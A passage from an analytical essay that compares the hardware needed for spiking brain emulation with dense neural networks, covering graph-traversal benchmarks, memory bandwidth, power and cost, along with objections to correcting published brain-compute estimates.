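| Aurora | 69,373 | 0.069 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $9 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 0.022 | $8 \times 10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{19}$ |

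The brain's estimated FLOP/s is nearly 90 times higher with Frontier's ratio than with the original one, though nothing about the brain has changed. Computers have simply become better at dense arithmetic much faster than they have become better at searching graphs. (Aurora's ratio may be slightly off, because the two tests needn't have used the same number of its nodes.)

The ratio also depends on the number format. NVIDIA reports 410 trillion TEPS on a cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs, which topped the November 2025 Graph500 list. Each H100 has a peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix products, which gives 0.75 TEPS per thousand FLOP/s. With the 16-bit peak of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, the ratio is 0.05. The conversion therefore depends more on the choice of computer and number format than on the brain, and the resulting FLOP/s figures are not worth using.

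TEPS is more informative without the conversion. Using AI Impacts' range for a brain, the cluster's record TEPS is equivalent to between 0.6 and 23 brains. If the same cluster ran dense networks at 40% of its 16-bit peak, it could supply about 3,300 times the $10^{15}$ FLOP/s anchor. Dividing this by the number of brains gives a gap of 140 to 5,100 times, which overlaps the range calculated from peak FLOP/s.

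However, this comparison is too favorable to the emulation. The benchmark's graph had 35 trillion edges, five to nine times fewer than the synapses that AI Impacts assumes, and the edges have no weights or delays. The best graph programs also skip a large share of the edges, which still count toward the score. Late in a search, they go through the vertices they haven't found yet and stop checking each one's edges as soon as they reach a neighbor they have already found. A spiking simulator can't skip edges this way, because it has to deliver each spike to all of its targets.

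The benchmark also includes no neuron updates, and its timing is much less demanding. One search of the record graph took around 85 milliseconds, during which a real-time emulation would have to finish 850 time steps. These differences probably explain why the record run traversed 50 billion edges per second on each H100, while an RTX 4090 delivered only 3.5 billion synaptic events per second on the microcircuit. AI Impacts correctly describes its figure as a lower bound on the communication that a simulation would need.

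Neurons also have more connections than the vertices in benchmark graphs. A benchmark vertex has 32 on average, while AI Impacts estimates 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, counting both inputs and outputs. It expects this to make only a small difference, with the computation required growing slightly faster than the number of edges. But long lists of synapses should help, since a program can read each list in one run, at least until it divides the list among thousands of chips.

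### Bandwidth, energy and cost

The next table compares an emulation with a batched dense system in three other units. The emulation is again 1.1 million microcircuits, which together have $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ synapses and about $1.07 \times 10^{15}$ synaptic events per second. The dense system does $10^{15}$ useful FLOP/s.

| Unit | Emulation | Dense system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic (trillion bytes per second) | 7,500 to 144,000 | 4.8 | 1,600 to 30,000 |
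| Power (kilowatts) | 79,000 | 3.8 | 21,000 |
| Hardware and electricity (dollars per hour) | 43,000 or more | 3.70 | 12,000 or more |

The estimate of the emulation's memory traffic leaves out the neurons' own data and assumes that each event moves 7 to 135 bytes, depending on whether the ring buffers fit in the cache. The dense network's estimate assumes a batch just large enough to be compute-bound on a Rubin GPU. Running a single copy of the dense network would instead require about 1,000 trillion bytes per second, which lowers the ratio of the emulation's traffic to the dense network's to between 7 and 140.

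Bandwidth is a better guide than peak FLOP/s to what limits a single copy of a dense network. For an emulation, bandwidth doesn't account for the time lost to scattered memory accesses and waiting. The RTX 4090 and the Graphcore machine both left nearly all of their bandwidth unused. Choosing hardware for an emulation by bandwidth alone could result in a machine dozens of times too slow.

The emulation's power figure is based on the RTX 4090, which uses 71 joules to simulate one microcircuit for one biological second. For the dense system, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, \$7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and $10^{15}$ useful FLOP/s takes about two and a half chips.

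Comparing energy use requires no convention about which operations are useful. But the measurement covers whatever equipment was metered, ignores speed, and depends on how long a chip sits idle. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks machines by edges traversed per joule, and the best result on large graphs is 6.3 billion. At that efficiency, the emulation's synaptic events would take 170 kilowatts, about 470 times less than the simulation's measured energy implies. Much of the emulation's power therefore seems to go to neuron updates and waiting, so its power use could fall substantially without any change in the number of synaptic events.

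Carlsmith uses energy differently, to put an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit at a given temperature. At body temperature, the brain's roughly 20 watts could power at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more than $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computation than the method's bounds allow. The limit applies to the brain's own use of energy, so it doesn't indicate how much energy a GPU would need to imitate the brain.

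Colossus's hardware, spread over three years, costs about \$1.33 per chip per hour, and electricity at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 15 cents. The emulation's \$43,000 pays for about 29,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, just enough to store the synapses. At the utilizations measured on the Titan RTX and RTX 4090, running in real time would take six to eighteen times as many chips. Renting would cost more in both cases, because the price also has to cover the owner's buildings, staff and profit.

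Prices based on TEPS have not fallen as AI Impacts expected. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* gives a price of \$0.26 per hour for a billion TEPS and estimates that the number of TEPS a dollar buys grows tenfold every four years. At that price, a brain's worth of TEPS cost \$4,700 to \$170,000 per hour, and AI Impacts expected this to drop below \$100 within seven to fourteen years. Its comparison used the November 2014 Graph500 list.

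Eleven years later, at the cost derived from Colossus, the record cluster supplied a billion TEPS for about 3 cents per hour. The price had fallen about ninefold, whereas the AI Impacts trend of a tenfold drop every four years would have cut it more than 500-fold. A brain's worth of TEPS still cost \$530 to \$19,000 per hour. AI Impacts had based its trend on the relationship between TEPS and FLOP/s, which later broke down.

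Cost is the measure that matters most to a buyer, but it depends on market demand as well as engineering. AI companies bid up the price of chips whose matrix units an emulation would barely use, so a fall in demand for AI could make emulation cheaper without any technical progress.

### Objections to correcting the comparison

Biology is a much larger source of uncertainty than hardware. The levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible require $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith says his own numbers "should be held lightly". On this view, a hardware correction of two or three orders of magnitude matters little.

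For emulation at the level of spiking networks, hardware always shifts the ratio in the same direction if the baseline is a batched dense network, so uncertainty about biology doesn't cancel the bias. Once the spiking model is chosen, the useful operation count is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, which is less than the correction for utilization.

The objection is stronger for detailed neurons. The roadmap's electrophysiology level needs about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ useful FLOP/s once its units are corrected, which is 120,000 times as many as the scaled-up microcircuit. Simulations of such neurons also use hardware more efficiently, at around 2% of peak by the earlier estimate, so the correction relative to a dense system is only about twentyfold, and the choice of model matters far more than the choice of hardware.

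Some of the measured gap may also reflect immature software. Pronold and colleagues nearly doubled the speed of NEST by changing the order in which it fetched data. NVIDIA argues that GPUs can now handle the largest sparse problems as well as dense ones, and its Graph500 record is good evidence. Its engineers rewrote the message system so that GPUs could send and combine messages without going through the CPU. In June 2025, a cluster of H100s in the same Dallas data center scored 127 trillion TEPS with 512 nodes. In November, NVIDIA used about twice as many nodes and scored more than three times as high, roughly 60% more per node on the same type of chip.

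Far fewer engineers have worked on spiking simulators than on AI software, so there is probably a lot left to gain. If a simulator could use all of an RTX 4090's bandwidth for reading synapses, its utilization would rise to about 1.6%, and the ratio of peak FLOP/s would fall to around 240. Dense networks could gain at most a factor of 2.5, by going from 40% to 100% utilization. However, supercomputer makers have been tuning HPCG for over a decade, and it still runs at about 1% of Linpack's speed on most of the top machines. Better software could plausibly remove the worst case in the table, but it is unlikely to bring sparse work anywhere near dense utilization, and it can't eliminate the memory needed to store measured synapses.

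Carlsmith's sparse FLOPs assumption leads to a different objection, that the work in a sparse computation should depend only on its nonzero entries, since a silent synapse requires none. This is correct for counting operations, and it is why the emulation figure fell from $10^{18}$ to $10^{16}$.

Processing a nonzero entry requires more data movement in a spiking network than in a dense one. Delivering one spike through one synapse moves at least 7 bytes for a single addition. A 16-bit weight in a dense layer takes 2 bytes, and with a batch of 220 the chip does 440 operations each time it reads one. The spiking network therefore moves at least 1,500 times as much data per useful operation.

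A reader commenting on AI Impacts' page calls FLOPS "a meaningless measurement" for the brain because the brain doesn't fetch, decode and execute instructions as a processor does. The reader also considers FLOPS a poor measure even for computers, since a program can keep a processor fully busy while doing little floating-point arithmetic. One alternative is to compare how many operations in each computation can run in parallel, how many have to wait for earlier ones, and how often the sequence repeats.

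Two simulations can need the same number of FLOP/s but differ in how quickly they must finish each step. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so simulating one 1,200 times faster than real time takes roughly as many FLOP/s as simulating a human brain in real time. But the mouse simulation would have to finish each step in less than 0.1 microseconds, which is less time than a message takes between two computers, so no cluster of today's machines could run it, however high its peak FLOP/s.

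Even computations with similar shapes can need very different hardware. An emulation with 0.1-millisecond steps does 10,000 steps in sequence every second, with about $10^{12}$ useful operations in each. A dense network with 100 layers that produces 100 outputs per second also runs 10,000 layers in sequence every second. If it does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, each layer takes $10^{11}$ operations. The two computations are therefore equally deep, and the emulation is only ten times wider. The rest of the gap, which can reach a factor of more than a thousand, depends mostly on how many operations the machine can do each time it reads a number from memory.
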